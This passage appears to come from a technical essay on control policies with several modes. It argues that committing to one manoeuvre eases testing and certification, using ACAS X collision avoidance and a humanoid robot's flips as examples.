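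Random choice also makes testing harder. If a policy chooses a dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time in some state, testers need about 300 runs from that state for a 95% chance of seeing it once. With a deterministic controller, they need only one run to see what it chooses. Another advantage of ACAS X is that its decisions come from a fixed table, which regulators can standardise and certify.

A policy with several modes can avoid much of this by committing to one for a whole manoeuvre. It could draw a hidden variable once, as some of the policies described earlier do, and keep it until the current plan is no longer likely to succeed. The vehicle that chose a side again ten times a second would then pass the obstacle every time, and it could signal its chosen side to other vehicles.

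Existing systems combine commitment with keeping some options open. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, ACAS X sometimes delays its instruction until it is clearer which will end up higher, and then discourages reversals. The humanoid can abandon a flip but cannot resume it. ACAS X keeps its alternatives in a cost table, and the humanoid keeps them in separate networks. Their success is therefore evidence for commitment, but it doesn't show that a single policy needs several modes.

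Even with commitment, the switches need testing. Free switching among three behaviours allows six different changes, while the humanoid's one-way order allows three. Each change needs a trigger that works early enough, whether the alternative is inside or outside the policy.
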